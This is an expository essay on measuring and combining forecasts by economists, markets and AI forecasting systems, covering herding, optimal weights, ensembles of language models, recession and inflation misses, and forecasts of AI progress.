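A language model's developer chooses how bold its forecasts are and may collect any prize money they win. Suppose ten bots all estimate a 60% chance of an event, and the most accurate forecast wins the whole prize. If all ten answer 60%, each can expect a tenth of the prize. A bot that answers 61% wins all of it if the event happens, so its expected share rises to 60%, while its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. If the other developers respond in the same way, the contest can end with six bots answering 100% and four answering 0%, which is the same result as in Laster and colleagues' model.

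Contests with many questions weaken this incentive to exaggerate, because one bold forecast matters less. It returns when a few questions decide the ranking, or when a developer can enter several versions and needs only one to win. The same leaderboard can encourage some developers to copy the market price, which is the safer way to get a respectable score, and others to exaggerate, because they have to depart from the price to finish first. Error correlations cannot reveal these motives, but a developer's records of adjustments made before a contest could.

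### Hiding or falsifying the consensus

An experiment can separate herding from shared errors. A researcher asks a frozen model for forecasts with the consensus hidden, then again with a displayed consensus that has been moved up or down at random. Suppose the model forecasts 61% when the displayed consensus is 70%, and 45% when it is 50%. The 20-point change in the consensus moved the forecast by 16 points, so the consensus has a weight of 0.8 in the forecast. If the model's forecasts matched the consensus only because of its training data or the news in its input, changing the displayed figure would not affect them.

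A model that gives the consensus a weight of 0.8 is herding only if the consensus should get less weight than that. Once the questions resolve, the researcher can check this by running Romer and Romer's regression, replacing the private forecast with the forecast the model made when the consensus was hidden from it, and the Federal Reserve's forecast with the true consensus. The coefficient β then measures how much weight the consensus should get.

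The model went 80% of the way to the consensus. If β is 0.5, it should have gone only halfway, so it was herding. If β is 0.95, it should have gone further than it did.

Measuring the weight the model gives to the consensus takes an afternoon, but estimating β takes much longer. If the forecasts the model makes without seeing the consensus typically differ from it by 15 percentage points, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 500 independent questions would give a 95% interval for β of about ±0.23. A model with search must not be able to look up the real consensus, or it may notice that the displayed figure is false.

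The researcher can also vary the stated source of the false figure. If a model gives the figure the same weight whether it is attributed to a market or to an anonymous visitor to a website, the model takes no account of how reliable the source is. To test for the reputational shading that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the researcher could tell the model in some runs that a client will compare its forecast with the consensus, and in others that the forecast is anonymous.

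Finding the source of shared errors requires an experiment that changes one common input at a time. For example, two models that were given the same articles could each run their own search instead. If the correlation between their errors falls, the shared articles caused part of it. If it stays the same, training is the more likely cause, and giving the models different news won't make their errors more independent.

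## Combining forecasts

Averaging forecasts cancels only the errors that the forecasters don't share. The value of a second forecast therefore depends on its accuracy and on how correlated its errors are with those of the first. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger used these two factors in a formula for the best weight to give each forecast.

### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose economists A and B both make unbiased forecasts. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the variances of their errors, and let c be the covariance, which equals the error correlation ρ times σ_A times σ_B. If a client puts a weight of w on A's forecast and 1 − w on B's, the combined error has a variance of

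V(w) = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best weight on A and the variance it achieves:

w* = (σ_B² − c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c)

V(w*) = (σ_A²σ_B² − c²) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c)

If the errors of forecasts A and B have variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6, then their covariance, c, is 0.735 and the best weight on A is about 0.74.

| Forecast used | Error variance |
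|---|---|
| B alone | 1.50 |
| A alone | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.99 |
| 74% on A, 26% on B | 0.93 |

B is clearly the worse forecaster, but a client who has A's forecast should still give B's some weight. Equal weights, however, barely improve on A's forecast alone, and would make the combined forecast worse than A's if B's variance were above 1.52. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit would drop to 1.11.

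The best weight on B can be negative. Suppose B's error is always 1.5 times A's. If A forecasts inflation of 3%, B forecasts 3.5% and the outcome is 2%, a client who puts a weight of 3 on A and −2 on B gets 3 × 3% − 2 × 3.5% = 2%, which matches the outcome. In general, the best weight on B is negative when ρ is greater than σ_A/σ_B.

### Why simple averages often win

The client has to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors. Economists have often found that weights estimated this way do worse than a simple average, a result that Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained in 2009 that the best weights usually reduce forecast error only slightly compared with equal weights, and that errors in estimating the weights add more forecast error than that.

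Under the formula for V, using a weight w other than the best weight w* raises the variance by D(w − w*)², where D = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. When a client estimates the weight from n independent past outcomes, the estimation error adds about V(w*)/n to the variance on average. In the example, it adds 0.93/n, while the best weights give a variance 0.061 lower than equal weights do. Estimated weights therefore do better than equal ones, on average, after about 15 outcomes.

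That is only four years of quarterly forecasts, but members of a survey panel are usually closer in accuracy than A and B. If B's variance were 1.1, the best weight on A would be 56% and the gain over equal weights only 0.003. Estimated weights would then need about 280 outcomes, or 70 years of quarterly data, to beat equal weights.

Larger panels make the problem worse because the error from estimating the weights grows roughly in proportion to their number. The European Central Bank's survey has nearly 60 forecasters but has run for only a little over 100 quarters. Members also skip rounds, forecasts overlap, and a forecaster who did well in one decade may not do so in the next. In 2013, Véronique Genre and colleagues compared methods of combining this panel's forecasts. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, cite that comparison as evidence that equal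 weights work consistently well across periods, variables and horizons.

A compromise is to use weights partway between the equal and estimated ones. In the first example, after 15 outcomes, equal and estimated weights each give an expected variance about 0.06 above the minimum. Weights halfway between them give one only 0.03 above it.

Ren and Wang gave Qwen, a language model, the panel's forecasts and the outcomes for the previous three quarters and asked it for a combined forecast. One year ahead, Qwen's percentage errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average. The gain was about 23% for growth and 6% for unemployment, with no clear gain for inflation. Two years ahead, the overall gain was not statistically significant.

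This is weak evidence that a language model can find better weights. The prompt also instructed Qwen to correct for the experts' slow reactions and to follow recent trends, so its answer could lie outside the range of the experts' forecasts. When Ren and Wang removed any one of their three instructions, the gain fell to 3 or 4% and was no longer significant. The prompts also named the quarter, and the survey goes back to 1999, so Qwen may have used outcomes from its training data.

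### How many forecasters a panel is worth

For a panel of k equally accurate, unbiased forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r, the benefit of averaging comes down to one number:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel's effective number of forecasters is the number with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Statisticians make the same correction for questions that share an outcome. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the average correlation between forecasters' errors.

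Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.26. Adding more models can't raise the figure above 1.30. Spiro's paper gives this limit, as 1.3, for three models.

Even with an effective number this low, averaging can help. Spiro concludes that someone who consults all three models is barely better off than someone who consults one, but the paper's own scores, biases and correlations imply that a simple average of the three would have had a Brier score of about 0.150. Claude, the best of them, scored 0.161, and the three models' mean score was 0.175. Many differences between leading forecasters are smaller than this improvement.

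The average of several forecasts can never score worse than its members do on average. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in the mid-1990s that, for squared errors,

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average

If two forecasters give an event 60% and 80% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. The difference is also 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. But 0.09 is worse than the better forecaster's 0.04, so an average forecast won't necessarily beat the best individual one.

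Answers from one model run many times vary much less than answers from different models. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent ones, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, but would have reduced it by at least 74% if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

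When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, their answers ended up 93% closer together, but the error they shared hardly changed. Copies that revised without seeing any other answers improved at least as much. The models were small and the questions asked for estimates, not forecasts, but a developer should not take agreement among copies that have seen one another's answers as evidence that the answer is right.

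Epidemic forecasters have had a similar experience with statistical models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from 28 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports that the combined forecast's error was 66% of that of a baseline that repeated the latest figure. The figure was 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model. Among a subset of models that forecast cases, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.60.

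The combination had a 1% lead over the best model, which Dudley and Eisenberg consider disappointing, but nobody knew in advance which of the 28 models would be best. The combination's error was 24% lower than the median model's, close to the reduction of about 22% that the formula predicts for 28 equally good models with a correlation of 0.60. That correlation comes from a different set of forecasts, so the close match may be partly luck, but the combination seems to have done about as well as it could with these models.

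### Choosing the members of an AI team

In an early test of an AI crowd in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 language models' forecasts on 31 questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. A test with so few questions could easily miss a considerable gap, and developers have since replaced those models. But combining forecasts is still standard practice. Most winning bots combine several, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

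A larger team can forecast worse than a smaller one. In the Summer 2026 contest against professional forecasters, Wilson reports a head-to-head score of −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274. The larger team gave about 11% less probability than the professionals did to what happened. There was too little data to estimate 274 separate weights well, but it worked well to choose ten bots by their record on other questions and weight them equally, which requires only enough data to tell good bots from poor ones.

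A model can be worth including for reasons other than its accuracy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models a developer should use when the budget allows five forecasts per question. The researchers, from the forecasting startup Mantic, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They scored all 101 combinations of five forecasts that included no more than three from any one model, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament.

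The best team used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it.

| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

On this scale, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

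The argument is sound, but the ranking may be due to luck. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to measure how much its score fell when a model was removed, and they give no confidence intervals. If two teams' scores typically differed by 15 points on a question, the difference in their averages would have a standard error of 1.4 points, almost as large as the loss from removing Grok. Testing the chosen team on a later tournament would show whether Grok was still as hard to replace.

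Douven used an algorithm to weight the forecasts of 15 models that had no web search. On the 94 questions that were new to every model, the simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Weights from a logistic regression fitted to 160 earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241. A small neural network scored 0.264, so there was no sign that a more complicated formula would help.

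The size of a model's weight correlated 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and almost not at all with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. This agrees with Bates and Granger's formula, in which a poor forecaster can be useful if its errors help predict the others' errors.

But the regression probably improved the score partly by making overconfident forecasts more cautious, as well as by weighting them better. Douven found a simple rule that scored 0.243 on the same questions using only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. It passes the difference between their two probabilities through a curve that always gives a forecast from 27% to 73%. Caution alone would have brought the average's score close to 0.25.

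Caution can't explain all of the regression's advantage, though. The regression ranked the true statement above the false one in 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for the simple average, and making all of the average's forecasts more cautious would not have changed their order. The regression had a lower error than the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them. The result is promising for crowds whose members differ greatly in quality, but a larger test could easily give different weights.

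If a developer doesn't have enough data to estimate weights, grouping similar models is a safer way to use what is known about their errors. Suppose four models are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, but three make identical errors and the fourth makes independent ones. A simple average gives the three similar models 75% of the weight and has an error variance of 0.63. Averaging those three first, and then averaging the result with the fourth, lowers the variance to 0.50.

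### Asking a model to do the combining

Alur and colleagues tested several ways to combine ten runs of their AIA Forecaster on the 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A language model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
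| Median | 0.1138 |
| A supervisor investigates disagreements with new searches | 0.1125 |

A single run scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. In the first, combining runs improved the score to 0.1140, which implies that the runs' errors had a correlation of about 0.96. At that correlation, combining an unlimited number of runs would only improve the score to about 0.1135. On a harder set of questions, most of the benefit also came from the first five runs.

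Asking a model to judge the ten forecasts lost much of the benefit of averaging. The searching supervisor did better because it could add information the ten runs lacked, such as a base rate on which they disagreed, and because it replaced the simple mean only when its confidence in the correction was high. But it beat the mean by only 0.0015, less than the 0.0017 difference between the two scores for a single run. The evidence that a supervisor improves on the simple mean is therefore weak, though the case against having a model pick one forecast is stronger.

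### Why averaged probabilities may need sharpening

An average of several probabilities can be too cautious even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33, so together they raise the odds to 5.44 to 1, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, which would be correct if both forecasters had relied on the same evidence.

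How much to sharpen the average forecast depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share. If the base rate is 50%, each forecaster's evidence is equally strong and the noise in it follows a bell curve, the average log odds should be multiplied by the effective number of forecasters, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Here k is the actual number of forecasters and r is the correlation between the noise in their evidence. The correlation between their errors on yes-or-no questions is a different quantity, because those errors also reflect unforeseeable outcomes. For ten people with a noise correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.8. Ten runs of one model that all found the same articles would need hardly any sharpening to account for separate evidence, though they might still need it if the model hedges.

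Platt scaling usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, but by this argument, it should push them away from the base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters find independent evidence that each raises it to 20%. The correct combined probability is 36%. Doubling the log odds of their average would lower the forecast from 20% to 6%. This may be one reason a correction that helped Alur and colleagues made forecasts worse on other questions.

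Sharpening also works badly when the members are overconfident. In Douven's test, averaging log odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, did worse than simply averaging the probabilities. If two models give 50% and a third gives 1%, the simple average is 34% but the log-odds average is 18%. The lower figure is an improvement only if the third model's near-certainty is well founded.

### Whether a forecast adds to the market price

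One forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing useful to it. Economists test for this with the regression that Romer and Romer ran on the Federal Reserve's forecasts, which relates forecast A's errors to the gap between B and A. If the coefficient on that gap, β, is zero, A encompasses B. For unbiased forecasts, β equals Bates and Granger's best weight on B, so it is zero when the correlation between the two forecasts' errors equals σ_A/σ_B. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, that correlation is 0.82. At any lower correlation, B adds something to A even though A is more accurate.

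Alur and colleagues ran a version of this test with the AIA Forecaster and market prices. They restricted the two weights to between 0 and 1 and made them add up to 1. In the larger test, they used 322 liquid markets (those with enough trading) on politics, economics and technology. They took forecasts on five dates for each market, 1,610 in all.

| | AI | Market price | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
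| Brier score, liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Weight, liquid markets | 0.33 | 0.67 | |
| Brier score, ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Weight, ForecastBench markets | 0.87 | 0.14 | |

On the liquid markets, the AI was less accurate than the price but received a third of the weight in the mixture, which scored about 4% better than the price alone. These figures imply that the errors of the AI and the price had a correlation of about 0.82, below the 0.94 at which the AI would have added nothing. They also imply that an equally weighted average of the two would have scored about 0.107, so a client could have had most of the gain without estimating any weights.

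The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so if Alur and colleagues calculated the interval as though all 1,610 forecasts were independent, the true interval could be up to 2.2 times as wide and might include zero. This was also a backtest, so any information from after the forecast date that the AI found in its searches would have looked like useful information that the market lacked.

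In the smaller test, which used 76 ForecastBench questions, the AI did better than the price, and the mixture did worse than the AI alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the AI's forecasts. But the interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, so a substantial contribution is still possible. With so few questions, the error in estimating the weight may have hurt the mixture more than the price could help it, as in the combination puzzle.

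A leaderboard can't answer this question. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored worse than the market price, but some of them could still improve a forecast based on that price. Suppose the price has an error variance of 1 and a client can add one of two AI systems:

| System | Its own error variance | Error correlation with the price | Variance of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
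| X | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Y | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

X ranks above Y and is the better choice for a client with no other source of forecasts, but Y is far more useful to a client who can already see the price. Contest organizers could show both rank and added value by publishing each entry's best weight in a combined forecast alongside its score.

### Mixing people and AI

Market prices largely reflect human judgment, so the AIA Forecaster's results on liquid markets are also evidence that an AI can improve a human forecast. But a less accurate AI may not improve it. In Spiro's data, the human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084, and Claude had 0.161. Ignoring bias, Claude could have improved the crowd's forecast only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.72. Spiro's paper reports correlations between the models but not between the models and the crowd. Researchers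 who compare people with AI systems could easily publish the correlation between the two as well.

The order in which people and AI make their forecasts also affects how much combining them can improve accuracy. Suppose ten economists each make a forecast with an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. An AI forecast has the same error variance, and its errors are uncorrelated with theirs. An economist who sees the AI's forecast should move their own halfway towards it.

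| Method | Error variance of one economist | Error variance of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the AI | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| All ten move halfway towards the AI | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| The client adds the AI afterwards, with a weight of 22% | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When all ten economists consult the AI, each one's forecast becomes much more accurate, but the average of their forecasts becomes less accurate. They have all added the same error, which averaging cannot remove, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A researcher who tested only individual economists would conclude that the AI had helped.

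The example favors the AI, since its errors would probably correlate somewhat with the economists' errors. It also assumes that the economists learn nothing from the AI except its number. If the AI pointed them to a statistic they had missed, they could each interpret it in their own way, and the panel might improve. But an institution can avoid the problem by recording the economists' forecasts before showing them the AI's. It could then use the separate records to estimate the weights later, and the economists could still revise their forecasts in a second round.

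## Recessions, structural change and policy assumptions

A client who weights forecasters by past accuracy assumes that the future will resemble the years in the record. That assumption can fail when most of those years were calm, or when the structure of the economy changes. A good record is also a poor guide if the forecasts assumed a policy that nobody carried out.

### Recessions

*How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), by the International Monetary Fund economist Prakash Loungani, gives the best-known count of missed recessions. It compares Consensus Forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries, mostly in the 1990s. Output fell over a calendar year 60 times. The consensus forecast was negative a year ahead in only two of those cases, and in about two thirds it was still positive in April of the recession year. In 2018 Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani extended the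 count to 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014, and found that the consensus had predicted five of them by April of the year before.

These counts are harsh on forecasters who report a mean. If growth is 2.5% in a normal year and −2% in a recession, the mean falls below zero only when the chance of a recession is above 56%. Recessions happened in roughly one year in ten in the longer sample. An economist who saw warning signs and tripled their estimate of the risk to 30% would still publish a growth forecast of about 1.2%, which would count as a miss. Testing probability forecasts is fairer, and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its panel how likely output is to fall.

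The usual defense of missed recessions, that nobody can forecast shocks, is a good one for 2020 growth forecasts made in 2019, before anyone had heard of COVID-19. It is weaker for forecasts made in April of a recession year, because many of the recessions had already begun by then, though some of the shocks came later in the year.

A researcher can separate a failure to foresee a shock from slowness to recognize it by fixing the date the shock became public and scoring the forecasts made before and after that date separately. Large errors in the earlier forecasts may be bad luck. If the later forecasts are still too high and come down a little every month, the forecasters were slow to recognize what had happened.

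### The inflation misses of 2021 to 2023

The Bank of England's inflation errors show a similar difference between short and long horizons. The table uses Coroneo's figures for 2019 to 2023, in percentage points.

| Horizon | Mean error | Median error | Furthest too low | Furthest too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 1 quarter | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.14 | 2.35 |
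| 4 quarters | 1.36 | −0.20 | 7.35 | 2.82 |
| 12 quarters | 2.13 | 0.40 | 8.50 | 1.64 |

One quarter ahead, the Bank's largest errors were about the same size in both directions, so it was not consistently late to recognize changes in inflation. A year ahead, the median forecast was slightly too high, but a few forecasts were so far below the outcome that the mean error was 1.36 points. The Bank seems to have recognized high inflation soon after it began. But the table can't show whether the Bank was slow to see how long high inflation would last, because the table combines year-ahead forecasts made before the surge with others made during it.

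In his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors in those years were "probably inevitable", and noted that outside forecasters' errors were barely distinguishable from the Bank's. That similarity is some evidence that the Bank was not uniquely incompetent, but it does not show that nobody could have done better. Coroneo suggests that the Bank and outside forecasters may have performed similarly because they all assumed the interest rates that markets expected. If so, comparing the Bank with its peers would not reveal a mistake in that assumption.

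Coroneo also distinguishes shocks from structural change, in which the relationships between economic variables shift. A model can still be right about everything else after a one-off shock, but after a structural change it will keep making the same kind of error until someone revises it. The Bank's staff use a good deal of judgment to adjust their models' results, and Bernanke warned that such adjustments can hide the fact that a model no longer fits. The review recommended keeping detailed records of each adjustment so that the Bank could later tell whether the model or the judgment had caused an error.

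### Ten-year productivity forecasts

Long-run forecasts are a hard test of whether experts notice structural change. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* examines three decades of ten-year forecasts of US productivity growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Forecast, per year | Growth over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
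| 1992–1998 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | not yet known |

The forecasters followed the recent past and missed the turning points. They did not raise their forecast of productivity growth until 2000, well into the internet boom, and it reached 2.5% just as the boom was ending. They lowered it in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. An error of one percentage point a year becomes large over ten years. Growth of 1.5% a year raises productivity by 16% in that time, while 2.5% raises it by 28%.

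In the 1990s, however, the panel had poor data. In February 1997 the official figures showed growth of only 0.7% a year over the previous decade. Later revisions raised the first estimate for 1996 from 0.8% to 2.7%. The panel's forecast was good compared with a baseline that used the data of the time. It missed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while projecting the published ten-year average would have missed by 1.4 to 2.0.

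Kishor's evidence on revisions does not explain the 2004 error. But thirty years contain only three non-overlapping ten-year periods, so the record is too short to show that economists are always late.

### Following relative accuracy through time

An average can hide which forecaster is better in a crisis. Suppose A and B forecast inflation for 40 quarters, 36 of them calm and four in a row turbulent.

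| | Calm quarter | Turbulent quarter | Average of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's squared error | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.49 |
| B's squared error | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.57 |

A leads on average only because so many quarters were calm. With eight turbulent quarters instead of four, A's average would be 0.88 and B's 0.84. B is the better choice for anyone who expects more than one quarter in six to be turbulent.

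Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a way to look for such changes in 2010, called the fluctuation test. The researcher takes the differences between the two forecasters' losses, as in the Diebold–Mariano test, but averages them over a moving window of m outcomes:

F = √m × (average difference in the window) / σ̂

σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differences over the whole record, adjusted for correlation between neighboring outcomes. The researcher moves the window forward one outcome at a time and compares the largest F, ignoring its sign, with a threshold. The threshold is higher than the usual 1.96 because the researcher is picking the most extreme of many windows. At the 5% level it is about 3.18 when the window covers a fifth of the record.

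In the example, σ̂ is 0.36 without the adjustment for correlation. With windows of eight quarters, F is −1.57 when all eight are calm and reaches 3.14 when the window includes the whole turbulent year. The second value is just short of the threshold, and the adjustment would reduce it further. Although the forecasters' ranking reversed, one turbulent year is not enough to establish that B is better in turbulent years. The client needs several turbulent episodes, perhaps from other countries.

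To pick out such episodes, researchers should again use something known when the forecasts were made, such as how much the panel disagreed, not the outcomes.

### Near-certain questions and short horizons

Tests of AI forecasters may also be dominated by questions with little uncertainty. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If a price of 3% is well calibrated, even someone who knew every answer could improve on its Brier score by only 0.029 on average. At a price of 50%, the possible improvement is 0.25. The average score therefore gives little information about how well a system forecasts when the outcome is uncertain.

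Short horizons have a similar effect. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of collapsing in any month. A forecaster who expects no change will nearly always be right about next month, but the chance of a collapse within three years is 52%. A record on questions that close within weeks can't show whether an AI system would judge the three-year question well.

The live records of ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests also begin only in 2024, so nobody knows how today's systems would have forecast the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic as they unfolded. Backtests are a poor substitute for live records here, because the signs of leakage that Eliseev and Seleznev found were largest around those two events.

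Benchmark organizers could make the average more informative by publishing separate scores for questions with uncertain prices and questions with long horizons. They could also run the fluctuation test on each system's lead over the market price. A frozen model answers enough questions for the test to use fairly short windows, provided that the questions don't all depend on one event.

### Forecasts of AI progress

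AI progress itself has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems in mathematics.

The event came within months. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*). A second solution followed on 20 November. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers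 check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

Whether a forecast of 5% was wrong still depends on the exact question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work on its own and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a mathematician found with Claude and released in November could hardly meet those conditions by the end of the year. A question about the prize money would probably take even longer to resolve. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends an unhurried evaluation that requires human understanding as well as correctness.

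If the question was whether AI would solve one of the problems, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. But events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Suppose a client thinks there is a 10% chance that these forecasters are badly calibrated about AI, so that events they give 5% really happen 30% of the time. This miss is six times as likely if they are badly calibrated as if they are well calibrated, so the client should raise the 10% to 40%. That increase is too large if the client heard about this forecast only because it failed, since 30 independent, well-calibrated forecasts of 5% have a 79% chance of including at least one such miss.

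A list of forecasts is better evidence, especially if it includes the successes. Todd (2026) scored a range of predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
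| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd also reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems. Experts surveyed later for Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected faster progress, giving a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

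These misses are all in the same direction, but they are not independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable at the time. The faster trend continued, and that made nearly every forecast too low. The productivity forecasts had the same problem, except that the data on AI arrived within months.

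Cotra's forecast went out of date even faster. In January, Cotra forecast the length of software tasks AI could handle by the end of the year, and in early March the forecast already looked too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

Some errors were in the opposite direction. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that some influential forecasts were far too high. Naam compared extrapolations from benchmark results with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

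Todd and Naam can both be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. A client who reacted to the missed mathematics forecast by predicting faster progress in every AI forecast could therefore make some of them worse. Any correction should be specific to what the forecast measures.

### Forecasts that assume a policy

A central bank's inflation forecast depends on the interest rates that the bank will set. Some banks assume that rates will stay where they are. Others, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, assume the path that markets expect. In 2010 and 2011, markets expected UK rate increases that did not happen, and in the years before 2025 they repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank of England later set. The staff of some other central banks, such as Norway's and Canada's, use models to project how rates would respond to the economy.

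Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 3%, assuming its interest rate will be 4%. The rate turns out to be 5% and inflation 2.5%, so the forecast was 0.5 points too high. If each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points, the bank would have forecast 2.7% had it known the actual rate. Then 0.3 points of the error came from the assumption and 0.2 from everything else.

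A forecast can also be wrong because policy changes after it is made. In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 13.1% for the last quarter of the year. In September the government announced a cap on household energy bills, and inflation that quarter was 10.76%. The cap explains at least part of the error.

A researcher can't simply regress forecast errors on the gap between actual and assumed interest rates. Central banks raise rates because of news about inflation, so unexpectedly high rates often come with unexpectedly high inflation. The regression could make it look as if raising rates causes inflation.

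Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright addressed the testing of such forecasts in 2008, in *Efficient Forecast Tests for Conditional Policy Forecasts*. A conditional forecast can fail an ordinary efficiency test even when it is the best possible forecast for its assumption, because the assumed path may differ from the path that people already expected. In a simple version,

expected error = θ × (expected interest rate − assumed interest rate)

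where θ is the effect of interest rates on inflation. If θ is −0.3, the bank assumes 4% and futures prices imply 5%, the error should average −0.3 points. The forecast is inefficient only if other known information predicts the errors after the researcher has allowed for this. Futures prices from the forecast date are useful here because later shocks can't have affected them, although they may themselves be biased, and the researcher still needs an estimate of θ.

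### "If X, then Y" questions

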